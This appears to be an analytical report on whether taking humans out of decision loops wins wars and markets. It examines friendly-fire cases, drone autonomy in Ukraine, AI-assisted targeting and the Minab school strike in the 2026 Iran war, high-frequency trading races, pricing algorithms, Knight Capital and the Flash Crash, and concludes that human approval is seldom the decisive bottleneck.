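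Most of the fighting in the Red Sea left crews more time. In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, said that its ships had fired 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6s, 20 missiles of two other types and 160 shells from their main guns over about 15 months. These figures don't give a success rate because they don't include the number of threats. Many of the targets were slow drones, which a ship can watch for minutes. The campaign shows that supervised defences can protect ships for more than a year. It isn't strong evidence about which engagements needed automatic fire, because the Navy has not published how many engagements its crews fought in each mode.

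### Kuwait, March 2026

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. According to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the first statement by CENTCOM, the American command in the region, Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely.

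The words "air defences" led many people to suspect a ground-based missile system such as Patriot, in a repeat of its friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003. Within a day, people familiar with the case told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S. Jets* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti pilot had launched three missiles. The Journal's sources were familiar with the initial incident reports, which investigators often revise.

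If that account is right, the Kuwait case involved a pilot firing without an automatic mode. A former Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he found it perplexing. He said a pilot should first query the other aircraft's identification signal and then, if it gives no friendly answer, go and look. He added that the F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft, and that the survival of all six crew suggests small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. A pilot who gets behind three jets that are not manoeuvring aggressively does not obviously have only seconds to decide whether to fire.

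He was, however, part of a force on edge. The day before, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait's Shuaiba port. Slow decisions do not explain every such loss. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, which is based on a copy of the Army's unpublished report, the drone went undetected, so neither a human nor a machine could have approved a shot at it.

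The inquiry into the F-15E losses had produced no public finding by early October 2026. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, wrote on 24 September that the investigation was still open and that the published information did not fully explain the misidentification. On 5 October the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire. It cited only CENTCOM's March statement and gave no cause for the incident.

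An opinion piece, Defense.info's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* (2026), argues that the accident in Kuwait would probably not have happened if the allies had used IBCS, an American command network that combines data from many radars into one picture and passes it to the best-placed launcher. A common picture would help prevent such accidents, and the lack of one contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 that Gettysburg shot down. But the claim about Kuwait is premature. If a fighter pilot fired, the network would have helped only if its picture had reached him or someone who could order him to stop, and the argument rests mainly on tests with ground-based launchers.

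### What people could stop, and what changed

The public record understates how often supervisors catch errors. When a crew stops a false engagement, there is no wreck and usually no inquiry, so the public hears about the cases in which supervision failed. The near misses of 1991 suggest that some errors did no harm, but Hawley does not say whether operators, luck or the software prevented it. No one can work out from published sources what fraction of Patriot's or Aegis's errors people have caught.

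The known failures suggest that a supervisor first needs information the machine lacks. Patriot's radar is meant to detect and classify an object, while people add what they know from other sources, such as where friendly aircraft are supposed to be. In 2003 a crew that looked only at Patriot's own display saw a missile because the display was wrong, and looking at it for longer would have changed little. The captain of USS Sides, by contrast, was a second observer who had formed his own view.

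In 2004 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, similarly recommended that Patriot move away from full automation towards keeping a person in the loop, and that crews train on confusing scenarios that included surprises. As a step in that direction, the Army designed a fire coordination centre for the battalion headquarters, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, to replace an arrangement in which two people in a van fought the battle. Hawley stressed that the Army would have to show that the centre produced better decisions and could produce them in time.

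After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force, which has authority over Patriot units in the field, forbade them to engage anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot launches stopped, and so did the friendly-fire cases. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile usually leaves too little time to ask permission, so the rule took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky Iraq fired no more missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017. A country that expects a large raid could not rely on them.

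In 2006 the Army tested a software upgrade meant to correct many of the faults of 2003. According to Hawley, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost or wrongly matched tracks, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The test unit had completed its training events without reaching the expected standard. The Army's evaluators concluded that the upgraded system demanded more of its operators than Army training prepared them for, but the request to release the software mostly left this finding out.

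The content of training improved more than its length. Instructors added cases like those of 2003 and taught crews to question Patriot's classifications. The Army also accepted that the machine could be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. But in 2017 he wrote that soldiers still moved on to other jobs before becoming proficient, and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

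He did not conclude that the Army should give up automatic fire. A crew that insists on checking each missile will lose to a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive at once. Trusting the system too little is as real a failure as trusting it too much. He advised building trust gradually and separately for each kind of situation, and giving operators hard cases and long experience. He also advised letting engineers revise a design after watching skilled crews use it. The Pentagon usually leaves such tests until the design is almost fixed.

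Following this advice takes time and money in peacetime, when an army has both. A force that waits until a raid is on the radar can only choose between the two settings of its switch, and neither gives the crew the practice they need to supervise the system effectively.

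## How much speed decided in Ukraine, Iran and earlier wars

A missile raid is over in minutes, but Kendall's statement that a force with a human in the loop will lose is about whole wars. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 seems to support him, since it took only 21 days. Its commander, General Tommy Franks, liked to say that "speed kills". The defence commentator Arkin (2003) wrote soon afterwards that speed had become the favoured explanation of the victory and that this could influence which forces the United States paid for next.

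### The fall of Baghdad

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist, tested that explanation using 176 interviews with combatants from both sides, including captured Iraqi officers. He worked out what else should have been true if American speed had kept losses low, then checked whether it was.

Many Iraqi soldiers had given up before the American columns appeared, which suggests that the speed of the advance did not break their will. In one battalion of 520 soldiers, 90 deserted before the bombing started, and the commander had already shown his officers a plan for surrender. In Nasiriyah, speed may have strengthened Iraqi resistance. A fast advance leaves little time to plan routes and tires out drivers, which may be why an American maintenance company got lost there and drove into an ambush. The ambush apparently encouraged Iraqi soldiers who had planned to desert to stay and fight.

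The Iraqi command's response to the American advance was clumsy and incomplete, but speed did not cause the paralysis that Boyd's theory predicts. After the invasion began, parts of four Republican Guard divisions, Iraq's best troops, moved into the Americans' path. Their headquarters probably followed the advance through observers in civilian clothes, who sent reports by courier.

Biddle concluded that the Iraqis' own choices did far more than speed to save Iraq's bridges, port and oil wells from demolition, though admirers of the campaign credited speed here too. If the Iraqis had wired the charges properly, an officer could have set them off in seconds by pressing a button, too quickly for any advance to stop him.

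Biddle argued that American skill and technology were so effective because the Iraqis fought badly. They shot poorly and often attacked tanks in the open. One American brigade killed an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 irregular fighters in two armoured drives into Baghdad. By contrast, in exercises in a mock city, US Marines lost about 100 men to defeat 160 defenders. If defenders like these had held Baghdad, the same fast drive would have killed far more Americans. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), Biddle had already rejected the standard explanations of the 1991 Gulf War, including the one that credited advanced technology.

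Iraqi prisoners had reasons to claim that they never meant to fight, and nobody can observe how a better Iraqi army would have done. Biddle therefore concludes only that Iraqi weakness may have been necessary for a victory with so few coalition losses. He does not show that speed was useless.

People who took part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq think speed mattered a great deal. In RealClearHistory's *How We Took Saddam and His Airport by Surprise* (2025), an American veteran of the campaign recalls crossing a river, fighting for 50 hours and then pushing on to Baghdad's airport instead of stopping to regroup. He thinks this denied the Iraqis the time to organise a defence. The Marine Corps Association's *Implications from Operation Iraqi Freedom for the Marine Corps* concludes that manoeuvre warfare worked. Neither account compares the advance with a slower one, but it is plausible that the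 airport would have been harder to take later. Other critics complain that Biddle sets the standard for a revolution in warfare so high that no real war could meet it. Even if he is wrong about how much war has changed, he could still be right about Iraqi weakness.

Whoever is right, the speed was that of armoured columns under human commanders. The decision to press on to the airport saved time because a person was willing to take a risk with tired troops, and it did not require taking humans out of the loop.

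Cavanaugh, a US Army officer, argues in *The Weakness of OODA* (2021) that fast tactics do not add up to a successful strategy. He accepts that the Coalition acted faster than Iraq in the 100-hour ground war of 1991, but says few people would call three decades of American policy in Iraq a success. He adds that autocrats can usually move first because they don't have to persuade anyone, yet North Korea does not get whatever it wants. Judging the 1991 war by three decades of policy is rather harsh, because the Coalition's immediate aim was to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and it did.

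### Drones under jamming in Ukraine

Neither side in Ukraine has been as weak as Iraq was in 2003, and both have had strong reasons to automate. Developers and soldiers usually give jamming as the reason. Most drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a video link. Jamming can cut that link or block the satellite signals the drone uses to navigate. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes autonomy mainly as an answer to this problem. Steckler is a former US Army aviation officer who has volunteered with groups supporting the front line.

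The most useful form of automation is terminal guidance. The pilot chooses a target, and if the link then fails, the drone keeps flying towards it. The human is out of the loop for the last part of the flight, since nobody can call the drone off, but a person has chosen the target. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. He adds that the strikes remain imprecise.

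One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300. If the drone itself costs $500 and the module raises its chance of reaching the target from 15% to 75%, each arrival costs about $1,070 instead of $3,300, and a pilot needs an average of 1.3 flights per arrival instead of 6.7. That is a large military advantage, and it would be just as large against an enemy who made decisions slowly.

Both armies also counter jamming without handing any decisions to the drone. A growing number of their drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries signals to and from the pilot. Jammers cannot block these signals, so the pilot stays in control until impact. Even where the problem is lost communications, then, autonomy is only one of the available remedies.

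Steckler gives no figure for the share of strikes that use automatic guidance, but he reports that every drone system still needs at least one pilot and many need a crew. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was recruiting more. The software that fits on a cheap drone detects objects about 30% less well than the best laboratory versions. Models that can reason about an unfamiliar scene are too slow for combat. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, says in Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Swarms of drones that coordinate with each other are still immature, and the head of one Ukrainian company called their progress "overstated" in January 2026.

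Interceptor drones, which hunt other drones, come closer to supporting the tempo argument. American firms backed by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, have supplied interceptors and attack drones that have together flown thousands of missions in Ukraine. Still, a slow attack drone gives defenders minutes to decide, as in the earlier calculation for a ship. Probably only the final approach, when the interceptor must follow a moving target, happens too fast for a pilot to do well.

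Steckler's main lesson from Ukraine is that scale drives the outcome between well-matched armies. Ukraine launches about 9,000 drones a day and fires millions of artillery shells a year. It has trouble getting enough components without China, and its own drones and jammers interfere with each other along the front. Catapults for the larger drones break after about 20 launches, and deciding to launch faster would not replace them.

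Speed has mattered more in adopting new equipment. Senior Ukrainian officials initially resisted FPV drones, and later fibre-optic ones, partly because they looked primitive, and Russia gained an early advantage. Ukraine has since cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. This supports Hegseth's argument about fielding new technology quickly, at least for drones cheap enough that an army can discard the failures. One soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it", which an army can't do with a missile-defence network.

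### Targeting in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested faster targeting on a much larger scale. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Steckler, citing the White House, puts the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000.

Planners relied on the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by the American company Palantir. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* says that it combines more than 150 kinds of data. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, reports that the United States first acknowledged in February 2024 that Maven's algorithms had helped choose the targets of particular strikes. The acknowledgement followed raids on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. By 2026 Maven also included Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands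 of targets* cites press reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

According to Steckler's summary, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, said image-recognition software raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. The official said adding Claude raised it to 5,000. Processing 13,000 targets would take 130 days at 100 a day, 13 days at 1,000 and fewer than three at 5,000. American forces took 38 days, an average of about 340 targets a day. If the official's figures are right, image recognition alone could have kept up with that average, and Claude's extra speed was useful mainly in the opening days, if at all. After that, something else must have limited the pace, perhaps the supply of aircraft and munitions.

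A system can process more targets and still misidentify them. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven recognised objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are from before Claude was added to Maven, so they may not describe the system planners used in Iran.

According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online military journal, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That would be true if one person made the decisions one after another, but fifty teams working in parallel would have 72 minutes for each. Planners had also prepared many of the targets before the war started. The 86-second figure shows how heavy the load was, but it doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a decision.

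#### The school in Minab

An elementary school in the southern city of Minab was among the first day's targets. Estimates of the dead range from about 150 to more than 180, most of them children. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have. In March two US officials told reporters that a military inquiry had preliminarily found American forces responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

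The Pentagon has not published its conclusions. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials planned to withhold the report until after the elections. The account of the causes below therefore comes from anonymous officials, most of whom spoke to Bloomberg.

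The school stood on land that was once part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and images from 2018 showed a football pitch and painted playground markings. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, an American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as military in 2026. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to detect outdated information, but it did not. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

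Other safeguards failed too. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which the administration had cut, reviewed the site. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the targeting platform had alerts to recheck old intelligence and that staff ignored them for "expediency".

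A slower planner who trusted the same database could have made the same mistake, and one official told CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that the failures went back years. But a planner who looked at a recent picture would probably have seen a school. If that check took half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. ProPublica reports that about 200 people once worked on preventing civilian harm, and they could have checked all the targets by working two and a half hours each.

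The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time for checks. Washington chose the date and scale of that assault, and the school was a fixed target, so the speed of Iran's forces did not set the deadline for this decision. Palantir has since added tools to Maven that search old intelligence for signs that a target is invalid, and they have reportedly found some anomalies. AI can therefore speed up checking targets as well as choosing them, provided commanders wait for the result.

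#### The outcome

Steckler judges that faster targeting greatly increased the scale of the American air campaign without bringing strategic success, and he compares the strike totals to the bomb counts of the Vietnam War. In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, published by Common Dreams, a news site openly hostile to the war, relayed a CNN report that the United States was considering further strikes on Iranian energy sites. The conflict was therefore not over after more than seven months. Scharre (2026) thinks cheap drones and AI are letting smaller states and armed groups offset American technological advantages. On his view, a side can do serious damage without ever deciding faster than its opponent.

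A slower opening might have let Iran disperse its forces or launch more missiles, which would count against this reading. The published totals are not detailed enough to show whether this is true, because they do not separate targets that could have moved or fired within hours from buildings that would still have been there a month later.

Israel's Lavender system in Gaza is also a poor test of the machine-speed argument, because the review times are disputed and the reviewers were under pressure from a long list of targets, not from a faster opponent.

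### What slows an army down

The tempo argument assumes that human approval is the slow step. Steckler uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight barriers to the US military's adoption of AI, and human oversight is only one of them. The others are unsolved technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, weak manufacturing, testing, and fitting new systems into existing units.

In 2023 Pentagon officials promised that the Replicator programme would deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds, mostly a drone that cost about $100,000 and had struggled against jamming in Ukraine. Committees from the different services had chosen the drone, and two offices had shared responsibility for buying it. Taking people out of the firing decision would not have made up the shortfall.

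Trust is another limit. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, an American warship's captain put off installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Steckler opposes cutting tests to save time because soldiers don't use equipment they distrust. The Pentagon, however, cut the staff of its operational testing office by nearly 74% in 2025. After a contract dispute with Anthropic in 2026, it also increased the number of AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight without adding matching capacity to evaluate them, according to another article in War on the Rocks.

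Steckler's strongest argument for moving quickly is that a major war would remove most of these barriers but leave too little time to build factories and retrain units. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16 fighters, and the first arrived 15 months later. This is a good reason to start producing and practising in peacetime, but not to stop asking for approval before a strike.

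### When deciding sooner paid off

Approval does slow some strikes. Steckler reports that American pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. How much that costs depends on how long the target stays. If targets leave at random moments after an average stay of T, the share still there after a delay of h is e^(−h/T):

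| Average stay | Approval takes an hour | Approval takes 5 minutes | No approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0% | 37% | 100% |
| 30 minutes | 14% | 85% | 100% |
| 1 day | 96% | 99.7% | 100% |

If a truck stops for half an hour, cutting the wait from an hour to five minutes gives most of the benefit of removing the person. Both wait times come from forces that kept a person in the loop. Removing the person makes a large difference only against a target that leaves within minutes, such as a launcher that fires and drives off, and none of these delays matter when the target is a building.

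The airport at Baghdad was an opportunity of the middle kind, lasting hours or days, and the Americans could exploit it because they had armour close by and faced a badly organised defence. A force that lacks the weapons to follow up, or has the wrong address in its database, gains nothing from deciding sooner. Not every fleeting target should be struck, either. The War on the Rocks article on targeting gives the hypothetical example of an enemy commander who is about to leave a compound and is also in contact with people quietly exploring a ceasefire. The strike would be lawful but would probably end the talks. A faster targeting system would only make someone choose sooner between killing him and keeping a chance of peace.

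## High-speed trading and automated pricing

Scharre compares autonomous weapons to high-frequency trading, in which a firm's computers buy and sell many times a second under rules that people wrote beforehand, so people are out of the loop for each trade. Trading is unusually well documented because the exchanges' computers record every order. Exchanges can therefore measure how long an offer lasted and who else was trying to take it, whereas armies rarely learn how long a target would have stayed in place or who else was about to hit it.

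### Racing for a stale price

Suppose a share trades at £10.00 on two exchanges, and a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at £10.01 on the first. Market makers are firms that constantly offer both to buy and to sell, and they earn the spread, the small gap between their two prices. A large buyer then pushes the price on the second exchange up to £10.04. The market maker's offer is now stale, meaning too cheap, and its computer needs 60 microseconds (millionths of a second) to detect this and send a cancellation. A rival's computer needs only 50 to send an order to buy, so its order arrives first. The rival pays £10.01 for shares worth £10.04 and makes £30, which the market maker loses. A third firm, whose order takes 55 microseconds, gets an error message because the shares are already sold.

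Economists call this latency arbitrage, latency being the delay between an event and the response. It differs from most decisions in war because every firm in the race already knows the right trade, so better judgment gives no advantage and the firms compete only on speed.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributes the race for speed to the way exchanges handle orders. An exchange accepts orders at any instant and processes them one at a time. Even if ten firms with identical computers saw the same news at the same moment, one order would still be processed first and take all the profit. Faster equipment changes which firm gets the profit but does not shrink it, so the race does not end by itself.

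This traps the firms. Suppose five equally fast firms compete for stale prices worth £1,000 a day, and each wins £200. If one firm spends £150 a day on a link that makes it slightly faster than the rest, it wins the whole £1,000. The other four then do better to spend £150 each and recover their £200 than to win nothing. All five win £200 again, but each keeps only £50. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on trading, still describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, the first case in the delegation game described earlier. It adds that investors end up paying, because market makers widen their spreads to cover their losses.

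### How often the races happen and what they cost

Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so they don't show who lost a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) includes these orders by using records that the UK's financial regulator obtained from the London Stock Exchange. The study covers about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in autumn 2015. It counts a race when at least two traders tried to take or cancel the same quote, some failed, and the orders came too close together for one to be a reaction to another.

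The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. A share's races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day, and 22% of the day's trading by value happened in that time. The margins were so small that random delays inside the exchange's computers let the order that arrived second win about 4% of races.

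Six firms won 82% of the races and also accounted for most of the losses, as one would expect if several firms are about equally fast and luck decides who wins. The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost investors about half a basis point (0.005%) of what they trade, and that the prizes total roughly $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from London, and under their other assumptions it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

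These data are now 11 years old. A 2026 study of the Chicago futures exchange CME, *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, found orders arriving within microseconds of each other and treats races as the leading explanation. But the exchange's public feed leaves out failed attempts, so the study could not rule out other causes, such as the exchange's own computers releasing orders in bunches.

### Who has to keep up

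Aquilina and colleagues cite research on Swedish data by Baron and others, who found that faster high-frequency firms earned significantly more than slower ones. *C++ Design Patterns for Low-latency Applications Including High-frequency Trading* (2023) describes a study of one share on the German exchange, in which a 1% longer delay was associated with a 0.9% higher likelihood that prices moved against the trader. Neither finding proves that speed alone earned the money, since a well-run firm may buy better equipment and also trade better. Still, the machine-speed argument is close to right for a firm that makes its money by trading on out-of-date prices.

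It is much weaker for everyone else. In London, traders outside the top six supplied 58% of the shares that changed hands in races, so many slower firms kept posting quotes even though faster ones regularly traded against those quotes before they could be updated. Aquilina and colleagues explain how this can make sense, and the invented numbers used earlier help illustrate their explanation.

Suppose ordinary investors pay a market maker £1,000 a day in spreads. A slow market maker loses £1,000 because faster traders always hit its outdated quotes before it can cancel them, so it breaks even. A fast one cancels in time in one race out of five, so it loses £800 and keeps £200. It would make the same £200 by picking off someone else's outdated quotes. Either way, the fast firm must pay for its equipment out of the £200, an expense the slow firm doesn't have. A firm that refuses to race can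 therefore survive if its spreads cover its losses, though it gives up the chance to profit from speed.

An investor who relies on judgment has even less reason to match the racers' speed, because the investor's advantage is knowing something others don't, and that takes days or months to show up in the price. A fund that buys £1 million of shares expecting them to rise by 2% stands to gain £20,000. At the rate estimated for London, the race costs it about £53. Aquilina and colleagues think ordinary households need not worry about the cost, though it adds up for large investors, who would pay about 17% less for trading if the races disappeared.

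The fund is safe partly because each loss is small and it can keep trading, whereas a navy that loses a race to a missile may lose the ship. The trading evidence therefore supports matching a rival's speed when only speed matters and losing is ruinous. It gives no reason to expect that the slower side must lose a longer contest, which is what Kendall claimed about war.

### Retailers that reprice at different speeds

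Online shops also use pricing software that responds to competitors, within hours or days. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices of allergy medicines from the five largest online sellers of them in the United States. Two shops could change a price within an hour, one changed prices daily, and two changed them early every Sunday. The fastest shops responded quickly to price changes by slower ones. For the same products, the daily shop charged 10% more than the fastest shop, and the weekly shops charged about 30% more.

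Brown and MacKay's model suggests why the shops that reprice weekly might not want faster software, although the tempo argument implies they should have rushed to buy it. If two shops set prices at the same time, each gains by undercutting the other, and both end up with low prices. If one shop can respond within the hour, the slow shop knows that a price cut will win it few customers before the fast one reacts, and that the fast shop will partly match a price increase. So the slow shop raises its price, and the fast shop raises its own by less.

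Take two shops whose goods cost them nothing, and suppose each sells 150 units, minus 10 for every pound of its own price, plus 5 for every pound of its rival's. Brown and MacKay's model covers a range of cases, of which these are the two extremes:

| | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same time | £10.00 | £10.00 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
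| One sets its price and the other then answers | £10.71 | £10.18 | £1,004 | £1,036 |

The fast shop gains more, but the slow one also gains. If it matched its rival's speed and the two went back to setting prices at the same time, it would lose £4 even if the software were free. Brown and MacKay find that when firms can choose how often to reprice, they end up choosing different speeds. (If both shops bind themselves to automatic rules that respond to the other's price, prices can rise further, even to the level a cartel would choose.)

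Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the five shops and estimated that the algorithms raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. In a letter to the British competition authority, MacKay and Brown warned that a fast algorithm may look competitive because the shop using it charges less, even though it raises prices at every shop. In a 2022 law review article, *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay and a co-author stress that a single firm with a superior algorithm can set off these price increases without any agreement among sellers.

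The evidence comes from one kind of product and five shops, which differ in many ways besides speed. The 5% figure also comes from a simulation, since nobody observed the same shops before and after they automated. Two shops can both gain only because a third party, the customer, pays more, which is not true of two armies. But the case refutes the general claim that the slower side in any competition must speed up or lose.

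Brown and MacKay also mention two Amazon sellers of a book about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other's program set its own at 1.270589 times the first's. Each full round raised the prices by about 27%, and the book eventually cost nearly $24 million. Starting from $50, that takes about 55 rounds. The error didn't depend on speed, and a maximum price would have stopped both programs.

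### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Trading programs can do far more damage in the same way, because they act on every price they post. Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The loss brought Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). This report's account of the causes comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the order's findings.

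To prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight's engineers rewrote part of the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked his work. When the market opened, the switch turned on the old function on the eighth server. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped this function once an order was complete, and had not retested the function. The server therefore kept trading after orders were complete. From 212 customer orders it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

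Knight's staff had more time than any Patriot crew. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent them 97 e-mails pointing to the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw a huge position building up on a monitoring screen that gave no warnings and did not display the limits. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. While trying to fix the fault, its engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began making the same error.

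An automatic limit would have helped Knight more than faster people. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of $148 million a minute, so a working $2 million limit would have tripped in about a second. A limit that tight might also have halted sound trading on busy days. But people can choose a limit beforehand without slowing any trade that stays within it.

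No rival's trading speed forced Knight to skip the check on the eighth server. If competition played a part, it was through the starting date. The SEC approved the exchange's programme on 3 July, and Knight wanted its customers to take part from the first day, four weeks later. The SEC blamed missing controls rather than this hurry, and concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. That check would have taken some of a technician's time in July and would not have slowed Knight's trading.

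### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash, trading programs did what their owners intended but produced a result nobody wanted. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is a report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The two commissions took no view on its findings. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to protect its portfolio against a fall. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

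For example, if 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. If fast firms pass those 9,000 among themselves five times, they add 45,000 to the volume, and the program then sells about 13,000, although no new buyer has appeared. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in shares and funds that went through in the worst minutes at prices at least 60% away from recent values.

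CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, objected to this account. It said the investor's orders were legitimate hedging and made up only 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million contracts, and less than 9% of volume while they were being executed. CME has an interest in defending its market, but its figures fit the staffs' account. A small share of the day's selling can move prices a great deal if it arrives when few people want to buy.

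At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at CME stopped futures trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, and CME credits the pause with bringing buyers back and starting the recovery. Futures prices did turn around just afterwards. Five seconds is 500,000 to a million times as long as the most common winning margin in the London races, but it is hardly enough for a person to work out what has happened. The pause covered only futures, and many individual shares kept falling for several minutes. The case that the pause helped is good but not conclusive, because nobody knows what prices would have done without it.

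### Slowing everyone at once

CME's pause applied to all traders, so waiting put no one at a disadvantage. Cramton and colleagues propose building a much shorter pause into ordinary trading through frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. A firm that is 50 microseconds faster gains from its speed only if the news breaks in the last 50 microseconds of an interval, or about one time in 2,000. Otherwise its rivals' orders arrive in time for the same auction. In the £10.01 example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel. If it didn't, the rivals would outbid each other for its shares, and the price would rise towards £10.04. The auctions would end the contest in speed, but machines would still make every trade with no person in the loop.

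Delaying orders protects slower traders only if something acting for them can react during the delay. If an exchange delays every order equally, a rival's purchase that would have arrived 10 microseconds before a trader's cancellation still arrives 10 microseconds before it. IEX, an American exchange that delays orders by 350 microseconds, protects certain orders because its own computer updates their prices without the delay.

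Aquilina and colleagues calculated the expected 17% saving from batch auctions by subtracting the cost of races from spreads on an exchange without auctions, but traders might behave differently on an exchange that had them. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that batching would also make small flash crashes less likely, since market makers could safely offer more shares at each price. This prediction is plausible, but it comes from the people who invented the design.

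Several exchanges have proposed various delays, but Aquilina and colleagues found no broad agreement among regulators on what to do. Exchanges also have a reason to prefer the speed race. Modern stock exchanges make their money from selling data and speed, not from trading fees, according to a summary of a talk by Budish from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency investment arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A regulator could still impose one rule on every exchange in its country, but nobody has that power over rival armies.

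## Cyberattack and cyber defence

Nobody can impose a pause on hackers the way a stock exchange can slow every trader at once, so people who defend computer networks take the tempo argument seriously. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security website, makes the argument with some care. Like the forecasters of hyperwar, its author argues that AI can speed up the steps around a person's decision but not the decision itself. If an attacker's AI finds and exploits a flaw within minutes, while the defender's AI has to send its proposed repair to a person for review, the author writes that this review is "the step that ensures we lose".

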